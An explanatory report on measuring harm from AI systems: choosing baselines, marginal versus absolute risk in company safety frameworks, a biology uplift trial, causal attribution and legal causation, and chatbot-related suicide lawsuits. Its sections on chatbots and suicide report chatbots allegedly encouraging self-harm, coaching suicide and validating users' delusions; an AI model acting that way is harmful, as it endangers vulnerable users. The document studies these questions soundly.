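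Near misses provide evidence from real markets. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour, leaving detailed records of how trading programs reacted to one another. Smaller disruptions are more frequent and can also be studied. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices. Since market news is unlikely to cause outages, they come close to a natural experiment. However, the effects of losing a tool may differ from the effects of a tool giving every trader the same bad advice. Near misses may also be a poor guide to crises that cause lasting damage.

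Researchers can repeat and vary shocks in a simulated market, but the results depend on how they design that market. Some simulations reproduce features of real markets, such as the clustering of volatility into calm and turbulent periods. This gives some reason to trust them, but a simulation can match past patterns and still be wrong about a new kind of trader.

It is more practical to test the steps that lead to a crisis, because they happen far more often than crises do. Wang and Saxena's simulation implies that accounts running DeepSeek-v4-flash will tend to sell together after a sharp fall, while those running GPT-5.6-luna will not. Individual stocks fall sharply every week, so a regulator could test this prediction within months if brokers recorded which model placed each order. If the prediction failed, the simulated crashes would be much less credible. Even if it held, regulators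 would still have to estimate how much selling the market could absorb on its worst day.

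## Choosing the baseline for comparison

Any measure of harm depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Wang and Saxena compared simulated crashes with and without AI agents. A regulator might instead want to compare the agents with the older trading programs they would replace, and the same crash could then look much less alarming.

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI triage tool to decide how urgently patients need treatment. The tool errs in 6% of cases, and each error leaves a patient worse off than the right decision would have. The staff it replaced erred in 8% of cases, the best tool on the market errs in 4%, and the previous version of the hospital's tool erred in 5.5%. Without a triage service, 20% of patients would have been worse off. The table compares the tool, which leaves 60 of every 1,000 patients worse off, with each alternative.

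| Baseline | Worse off per 1,000 under the baseline | Net change with the tool | Patients the tool harmed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 200 | 140 fewer | 0 to 60 | Is the tool better than nothing? |
| The staff it replaced | 80 | 20 fewer | 0 to 60 | Was it right to replace the staff? |
| The previous version | 55 | 5 more | 5 to 60 | Did the update make things worse? |
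| The best available tool | 40 | 20 more | 20 to 60 | Did the hospital choose the right tool? |
| The care each patient is owed | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | 45 | How many patients did the hospital fail? |

The harm column counts only losses, as counterfactual harm does. Most of its entries are ranges because the tool may fail different patients than the alternative would have. The last row assumes that patients are owed the care of a competent professional, and that such a professional would also have misjudged 15 of the 60 patients. The other 45 got less than they were owed, even if the staff the tool replaced would have done no better.

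The hospital could get a single figure for the staff baseline, instead of a range, by having the staff and the tool assess the same 1,000 patients. If each decision is either "urgent" or "not urgent", one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 patients, and the tool is right about 60 and the staff about 40. Replacing the staff with the tool would then help 60 patients and harm 40.

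The hospital can calculate this without knowing the right decision for the other 900 patients. That is useful because organisations often don't know how accurate their existing process is, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA*. Outcomes may take years to appear or cost too much to check, and people may assume that a long-standing process is safe.

### Is doing nothing neutral?

Comparing a system with no action can leave a failure to help uncounted, even though this baseline may seem neutral. Like the doctor who treats nobody, a hospital that closed its triage service would count as harming none of the 200 patients per 1,000 it left worse off. If the baseline is instead the best available tool, a system can count as harmful even when it helps overall. A hospital that introduced the 6% tool in a town with no triage service would spare a net 140 patients per 1,000, but would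 still count as harming at least 20.

The meaning of "no action" can also change. While the staff worked at the hospital, switching off the tool would have left 80 patients per 1,000 worse off. After the staff have left, switching it off would leave 200 worse off. The tool's apparent benefit therefore rises from 20 patients per 1,000 to 140, although the tool has not improved.

Because of difficulties like these, one philosopher quoted by Beckers and colleagues called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved concepts. Beckers and colleagues keep the concept of harm. Their default utility could represent what a person is owed, in which case a hospital that closed its triage service would harm the patients entitled to it, but a passing doctor who offered them no advice might not harm anyone.

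This approach requires somebody to decide what people are owed. It also ignores losses that leave a person above the standard. If patients are entitled to treatment within four hours, a tool that lengthens someone's wait from one hour to three does no harm by this definition.

### Marginal risk and drift

AI developers face the same choice of baseline when they assess whether a model could help someone cause a disaster. Many assess its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to some baseline, rather than its total, or absolute, risk. Releasing a model that only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine, for example, adds little risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider the marginal approach sensible in general and easier than measuring absolute risk.

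*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute rather than relative terms. A 5% increase means 5,000 more deaths a year from a cause that kills 100,000 people, but only one more from a cause that kills 20. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate what the risk would be if language models were not available. This method is harder to apply to the risk of losing control of an AI system, which has no equivalent without AI.

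A developer can compare a new model with a pre-AI baseline, such as the tools available before modern AI systems, or with a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that, with a post-AI baseline, every new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose it approves any update that leaves at most 5 more patients per 1,000 worse off than the previous version did. The current version reached that limit, and each later update also adds 5.

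| Version of the tool | Worse off per 1,000 | Compared with the version before | Compared with the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 55 | | 25 fewer |
| Current | 60 | 5 more | 20 fewer |
| Two updates later | 70 | 5 more | 10 fewer |
| Five updates later | 85 | 5 more | 5 more |
| Ten updates later | 110 | 5 more | 30 more |

After five more updates, the tool makes more errors than the staff it replaced, although every version passed. The fifth update would have failed under a fixed limit of 80, the staff's error rate.

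European transport regulators are stricter and require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This should prevent drift, but small increases in risk are hard to detect. If the hospital tested each version on 1,000 patients, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the hospital would usually miss a rise from 6% to 6.5%. Comparing every version with the same early one makes drift easier to detect, because the increases add up until they exceed the margin of error.

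### What companies and regulators use

OpenAI uses both fixed and moving baselines. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards for a model that gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union, uses the same fixed baseline. But Williams, Dreksler and colleagues also quote a clause that allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

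Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the company's earlier promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. The stated reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic now promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if Anthropic's own contribution is small. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules make drift easier to see, but Anthropic could still go ahead when the absolute risk is high.

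Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would reach the threshold, because the other could be used instead. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frameworks assess what a model "uniquely" enables, and warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually normalise intolerable risks.

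Microsoft's February 2025 framework compares its models with available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's standard depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

The argument for using competitors as the baseline is that strong safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use another company's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues reply that this is true only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the number of people harmed depends on the number of users. If one hospital's triage tool leaves 60 patients per 1,000 worse off, those patients are still harmed even if another hospital's tool errs in 10% of cases.

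Official guidance does not settle which baseline to use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow companies to use open models as a baseline when deciding how well to protect their own models from theft. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may do the same for other safeguards. The Code also relaxes a publication requirement for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

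*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing models with standard tools such as internet searches. It advises against comparing them with every available model, since some dangerous models already lack adequate safeguards. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't measure models against existing tools.

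### A trial with an internet-only baseline

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is one careful comparison of AI models with existing tools. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone on five biology tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

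The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

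Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is some evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

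The researchers had to construct the baseline by blocking AI websites and the AI summaries above search results. They also banned email, messaging and posting on forums so that nobody could get help from other people. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The trial therefore estimates what AI adds for a novice working alone with the internet. It doesn't measure what a new model adds for someone who already uses an older one, or how AI compares with advice from a skilled friend. A third group using an older model would have made the first comparison possible.

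The null result doesn't show that AI is safe in this area. The models are now well over a year old, and people with more training might have made better use of them. The tasks were also separate exercises in a laboratory the researchers had equipped, so succeeding at them would not show that a novice could complete a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

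### Whole information environments

Researchers can keep AI away from 76 people in a laboratory, but they can't remove it from a country's news, politics and conversation. In 2025, Lai and colleagues published the conclusions of a Carnegie Endowment workshop where 16 investigators and researchers discussed how to measure what generative AI has changed. One difficulty was the lack of data from before generative AI. Most research on disinformation and covert influence campaigns consists of individual case studies, so nobody knows how common or productive such campaigns used to be.

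Some questions need more than one baseline. To find out whether fake research papers are eroding trust in science, a researcher would need past rates of unreliable papers and past survey data on trust. Databases record retracted papers, but only journal editors and reviewers know how many papers they rejected.

Lai and colleagues consider scams an easier case, because authorities already tracked the money victims lost. Even then, a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose reported losses were $8 billion two years before scammers began using AI, $10 billion the year before, and $13 billion the year after. Losses rose by $3 billion, but the earlier trend would have taken them to $12 billion. That leaves $1 billion above the trend, some of which may come from other changes, such as a new payment app.

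Comparing people who use AI with people who don't requires no data from before AI, but AI may affect both groups. Suppose 20% of people would believe a falsehood without AI. With AI, 30% of users believe it, and so do 28% of non-users, because some of them hear it from users. The difference between the groups is only 2 percentage points, although AI raised belief by 10 points among users and 8 among non-users. Places that AI reaches later can provide a better comparison, as long as little of its output gets there in the meantime.

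An experiment that takes AI away from people won't recreate the world before AI, because their habits have changed. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years may have stopped reading news sites, and some of those sites may have closed. Suppose 20% of people believed a falsehood before AI, 25% believe it now, and 30% would believe it after a month without their assistants. AI has raised false belief by 5 percentage points compared with the past, but lowers it by 5 points compared with taking AI away now. Someone judging how the arrival of assistants affected public knowledge needs the first comparison, while someone deciding whether to ban them needs the second.

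## Attributing downstream harm to an AI system

Measuring how much harm an AI system causes in a population is a different task from deciding whether it caused one person's harm. Suppose that 108 of every million people who use a chatbot die by suicide this year, and that 90 of every million would have done so without it. The chatbot has added a net 18 deaths per million users, which is what a regulator would want to know. But none of the 108 families can tell from this figure whether their relative would have lived without the chatbot.

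### Finding the effect on a population

Researchers can count the 108 deaths but must estimate the 90. The table lists the main estimation methods from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What researchers compare | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | People who get the system by lottery and people who don't | Only the lottery separates the groups | More people drop out of one group, or the control group uses the system anyway |
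| Staggered roll-out | Places that get the system early and places that get it later | Without the system, both would have changed by the same amount | Their trends already differed before the release |
| Discontinuity | People just either side of a cut-off, such as a minimum age | Nothing else changes at the cut-off | Things the system can't affect also jump there |
| Outage | Times when the system is down and similar times when it works | The timing has nothing to do with the outcome | The outcome changed before the outage began |
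| Matched comparison | Users and non-users with similar records | The records cover everything that affects both use and harm | The groups already differed before the system existed |
| Case reports | Nothing | Investigators can judge what would otherwise have happened | The same harm is common among non-users |

Only random assignment makes the groups being compared alike, on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. But trials of rare harms must be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9 to 10.8 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need to follow about 4.8 million people in each group for a year. A smaller trial could measure suicidal thoughts, which are much more common, but researchers would then have to assume that suicides rise and fall with suicidal thoughts.

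Researchers can analyse a staggered roll-out with difference-in-differences, the method Wang and colleagues used on Reddit. Suppose a companion chatbot reaches region A a year before region B. Hospital visits for self-harm rise from 100 to 112 per 100,000 in A and from 90 to 97 in B, so the estimated effect is 12 − 7, or 5 visits per 100,000. If visits in A had already been rising by 5 more than in B every year, the chatbot probably had no effect.

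An age limit of 18 would let researchers compare people just below and just above it. However, many people also leave school at about that age, and some children lie about their birthdays, which might show up as a cluster of accounts with a stated age just over 18. Outages show only what happens when existing users briefly lose the system. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on the safety of chatbots for mental health, argues that risk develops over days or weeks of use. An outage of a few hours would reveal little about that risk.

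Matched comparisons cost little to run, but chatbot use and suicide can share causes that health records rarely contain. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani and Nguyen (2025) collected 53 accounts from people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Their reasons included lack of access to professionals and fear of burdening others. Research cited in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) links feeling like a burden to suicidal thoughts. People who feel this way may therefore be more likely both to use a chatbot and to die by suicide, even if the chatbot has no effect.

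The statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding devised a formula for how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. It uses the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users:

E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

For a relative risk of 1.2, the E-value is 1.69. To explain the whole association, a hidden factor linked equally strongly to chatbot use and suicide would need a relative risk of at least 1.69 with each. Feeling like a burden could plausibly be linked that strongly to both, so a matched study that found a relative risk of 1.2 would be weak evidence of harm.

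Causation may also run the other way. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. A survey taken at one moment would show the same link whether chatbot use caused the depression or resulted from it.

### Harm to people who don't use the system

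All these comparisons normally assume that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. This assumption fails when users pass on falsehoods or bad advice to non-users, which makes the harm look smaller than it is. It also fails if people use a chatbot instead of calling a busy crisis line, so that non-users get help sooner. Comparing users with non-users would then make the chatbot look worse than it is.

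Researchers can measure interference by randomising twice. In an invented example, they first choose which schools get a chatbot, then which pupils in those schools get access, and measure the share of pupils who try a dangerous diet.

| | Schools without the chatbot | Schools where half the pupils have access |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with access | | 15% |
| Pupils without access | 10% | 13% |

Within the schools that have the chatbot, pupils with access and their classmates without it differ by only 2 percentage points. But relative to the other schools, the share rose by 5 points among pupils with access and by 3 points among their classmates because of the chatbot, for an average of 4. The comparison with other schools works only if the advice rarely spreads between schools.

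### The probability of causation

Attribution in a single case depends on the probability of causation, the chance that a harm that followed an exposure would not have occurred without the exposure. Richens and colleagues use its technical name, the probability of necessity. Like counterfactual harm, it depends on an outcome that nobody can observe.

Data can still narrow it down. Let p1 be the risk of harm with the system and p0 the risk without it, and suppose that exposure is as good as random. At most p0 of the exposed people would have come to harm anyway, so at least p1 − p0 came to harm because of the system. Everyone in this second group would have been fine without it, and only 1 − p0 of people would have been. Dividing by p1 gives the share of harmed people in each case:

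max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

The lower bound on the probability of causation depends only on the relative risk. It is 17% for a relative risk of 1.2, 33% for 1.5 and 50% for 2. The upper bound is useful only for common harms. If p1 is 80% and p0 is 60%, the bounds are 25% and 50%, but for a harm as rare as suicide the upper bound is 100%.

The range is wide because a chatbot could prevent some deaths and cause others. All three rows below fit the example of 90 expected deaths and 108 actual ones.

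| Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Share of the 108 deaths that the chatbot caused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 17% |
| 30 | 48 | 44% |
| 90 | 108 | 100% |

The last row is far-fetched, but the middle one isn't. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) cites the classic result that if the exposure never protects anyone, the probability of causation equals its lower bound. That assumption is reasonable for asbestos but hard to accept for a chatbot that refers some people in crisis to help and may keep others company through a bad night.

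People choose whether to use a chatbot, so exposure is rarely as good as random. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 how to combine experimental data with records of what people do by choice. Suppose half of a population of a million use a chatbot, and 60 users and 35 non-users die by suicide in a year. The users' risk is 1.7 times as high, which would suggest that the chatbot caused at least 42% of their deaths. Suppose an experiment also shows that 80 of the million would have died if nobody had used the chatbot. If one person's use doesn't affect another's risk, those 80 include the 35 non-users, so 45 of the users would have died anyway. The chatbot therefore caused at least 15 of the 60 users' deaths, or 25%. It accounts for a net 15 of all 95 deaths, so the attributable fraction for the whole population is 16%.

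*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) acknowledges that even with both kinds of data, the bounds are often too wide for practical decisions, and it narrows them by adding partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved a general formula for exposures and outcomes with any number of levels, such as no use, light use and heavy use. Their bounds are the tightest that the data alone allow, so a court that wants a narrower range needs further assumptions.

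### Why courts ask whether the risk doubled

In most American civil cases, claimants must show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. If a judge treats the lower bound on the probability of causation as the probability itself, claimants need to show a relative risk above 2. In 1995, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that families blamed for birth defects. The court required their statistics to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, though it accepted that a smaller increase might be enough when combined with other evidence. A doubling rule is easy to apply, and it protects companies from paying for harms that would mostly have happened anyway.

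The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long objected that this treats a lower bound as an estimate. It ignores people whom the exposure protects, and it ignores when deaths occur. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people would die within a year, and an exposure brings all 10 deaths forward by some months and adds five more. The relative risk over the year is 1.5, which gives a lower bound of 33%, but the exposure hastened all 15 deaths.

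An overall relative risk can also hide large differences between people. Suppose 90 deaths are expected without the chatbot, 10 of them among people already in crisis, and the chatbot raises those 10 to 28 without affecting anyone else. The relative risk is 1.2 for all users but 2.8 for those in crisis, so the chatbot caused at least 64% of the deaths in that group. A court that looked only at the overall figure would reject every family's claim.

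Under a strict doubling rule, a company whose product raised a risk by 20% would pay nothing, however many people it harmed. Courts could instead award each of the 108 families 17% of full damages. If the chatbot never protected anyone, the company's total payment would equal full damages for the 18 deaths it caused. This might deter companies better than the doubling rule, but 90 families would receive money for deaths the chatbot didn't cause, and the other 18 would receive far too little.

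### Chatbots and suicide

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports that more than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year. That is about 9 per 100,000. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so at the world average about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports about 49,000 suicides in the United States in 2023. At that rate, nearly 15 per 100,000, the number of deaths among ChatGPT's users would be about 175,000 a year. Neither estimate accounts for the users' ages or where they live.

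With so many deaths, there would be many distressing final conversations even if ChatGPT prevented more deaths than it caused. At the lower rate, a relative risk of 1.2 would mean 21,600 more deaths a year, and 0.8 would mean 21,600 fewer. Reading the conversations of people who died can't show which is closer to the truth, because it leaves out everyone who survived.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the share hasn't changed, that is now about 1.8 million people a week. The estimate shows how many users may need help, but not how many of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, or whether talking to it made things better or worse.

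Surveys come closer to measuring harmful replies. The review of adolescents' AI use cites a survey of 3,466 young Americans in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures depend on how teenagers remembered and interpreted the conversations, and they don't show how many acted on what they read.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm to mental health, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, friends or partners. Four of the second-hand reports described a suicide. Raters identified apparent delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. These cases suggest that a chatbot might do harm by agreeing with someone who is losing touch with reality. But the study recruited only people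 who linked the harm to a chatbot, so it can't show how common such harm is or what would have happened without the chatbot.

Press stories are even weaker evidence. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three cases of suicide or attempted suicide in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. It advises caution about the stories' claims that people had become dependent on a chatbot, because those claims come from journalists and relatives rather than validated measures.

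*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* cites a handful of studies suggesting that AI tools designed for mental health can improve symptoms, though a general assistant may not have the same effect. The 16 mental health experts whom Ajmani and Nguyen interviewed considered human contact essential in a crisis. A chatbot could therefore help by leading someone to a friend or doctor, or do harm by replacing that contact.

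Together, these studies give good reason to think that chatbots have made some vulnerable people worse off, but they can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. A company with 1.2 billion users could learn more by introducing a new crisis safeguard in randomly chosen regions first and comparing suicide rates. A trial of individuals would need 4.8 million people per group, and a comparison of whole regions would need even more, which few other organisations could reach. The regional comparison would measure the effect of the safeguard rather than of the chatbot, but it would show whether changing a chatbot's replies can prevent deaths.

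### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have found

In July 2026, OpenAI faced about two dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT led people to suicide or other harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). A court in San Francisco is handling many of these cases together. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 more complaints from October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, so they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

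Families who sue over a death must prove causation, and the arguments so far concern what would have happened without the chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, allege that ChatGPT coached him to take his own life. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, arguing that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it and that it told him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Google makes a similar argument about a Florida man's death, saying that Gemini repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline (Bloomberg Law, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*).

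In the formula, earlier risk factors raise p0, which lowers the probability of causation if p1 stays the same. But a chatbot may affect people already at risk the most, which would raise p1 as well. The referrals are evidence that the chatbot sometimes responded well, but they don't rule out that other replies did harm.

In another case, the family's argument relies partly on the absence of risk factors. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of Mathias Habib, describes him as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. It alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering, and reports that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If this account is right, it removes some alternative explanations. However, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that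 54% of people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition, so the lack of one is only modest evidence that something new was responsible.

Judges have so far mostly decided whether cases may go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit over a teenager's death to proceed against Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a trial. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a case against OpenAI about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's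 *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling did not decide causation either. Other families' cases against OpenAI in San Francisco were still under way on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

### When several parties contribute

Many of these harms have several possible causes. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's allegation that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide. Google built the model, the school supplied the laptop and the child wrote the prompts. The but-for test can count all three actions as causes, because the harm might not have occurred if any one of them had not happened.

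The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a man loses £10,000 in a fraudulent investment after an assistant and an AI summary above his search results both told him it was safe. Either alone would have convinced him, so neither caused the loss under the test, because removing just one would not have prevented it.

Legal theorists have proposed asking instead whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were jointly sufficient for the harm. The assistant's answer, the fraud and the man's savings were sufficient without the summary, but the fraud and the savings alone would not have been. The assistant therefore counts as a cause, and so does the summary by the same reasoning. Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, however, a cause is the smallest set of events whose removal would have prevented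 the loss, so the answer and the summary are a cause only together.

None of these tests divides up the £10,000. One way to do that is to use the Shapley value from game theory. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds to the total when contributors are brought in one at a time, in every possible order. The assistant adds £10,000 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is £5,000, and the summary's share is the same.

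But the man also had to send the money. If he counts as a third contributor, his Shapley value is £6,667 and the two AI systems get £1,667 each, because no loss is possible without him and each system can substitute for the other. The Shapley value measures contribution, not fault, so a court would first have to decide whose conduct was wrongful.

Often nobody knows all the facts. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes an established approach that assigns probabilities to the unknown facts and calculates the probability that a given event was a cause. If there is a 40% chance that the man never saw the summary, there is a 40% chance that the assistant's answer was a but-for cause.

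Courts have occasionally used market shares to divide liability when victims couldn't tell whose product had harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue makers of a pregnancy drug that her mother had taken decades earlier, with each maker liable in proportion to its share of the market. This approach suits AI less well because chat records usually identify the assistant. Where they don't, as with an anonymous scam message, the possible models may differ greatly in how readily they write scams, whereas the drug makers had all sold essentially the same product.

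### Proving causation in California and the European Union

In California, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A factor doesn't normally count if the same harm would have happened without it, but courts make an exception when two independent causes would each have been enough to cause the harm. So the claim by the man who lost £10,000 wouldn't fail merely because two systems misled him. Since January 2026, state law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame other people.

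Suicide raises a further difficulty because California courts have traditionally held in negligence cases that a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person was able to control the impulse. Claims over violence by users face a similar argument. OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

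Whether a jury blames a product for harm may depend heavily on which other possible causes it hears about. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that, before trials in California over social media and teenagers' mental health, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence is directly relevant to what would have happened without the product, but it may also lead jurors to blame the family for harm that the product made worse.

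The European Union is making causation easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. But a court must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. It must also presume causation if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have created a similar presumption for claims based on a defendant's fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

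The EU's top court had already ruled in 2017 that claimants do not always need population statistics. The case concerned a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, although medical research had not established a link. The court held that national courts may infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing, the lack of any personal or family history of the disease and a significant number of similar reports. A family like the Habibs might have such evidence. But similar reports will accumulate for any product with over a billion users, so judges who rely on them need to ask how many there would be if the product were harmless.

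## Grading severity and combining harms into one score

A judge or regulator who wants to know how many similar reports there are about a product needs a rule for deciding which events to count and how serious each one is. Governments and researchers have written several such rules, and an event that qualifies under one may not qualify under another.

### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, separates AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four harms: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual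 property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

The European Union's AI Act sets a higher bar for a "serious incident" than the OECD does for an incident. According to the text quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights also count, but harm to communities is not listed. A two-day power cut caused by an AI system would be an incident for the OECD, but it might not be a serious incident under the Act, because engineers can restore the power.

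The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, and those involving the riskiest general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports. In September 2025, the European Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template for high-risk systems, which it aimed to keep in line with the OECD's work. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a common reporting framework with 29 items. Seven are mandatory, including the severity of the harm and its connection to the AI system.

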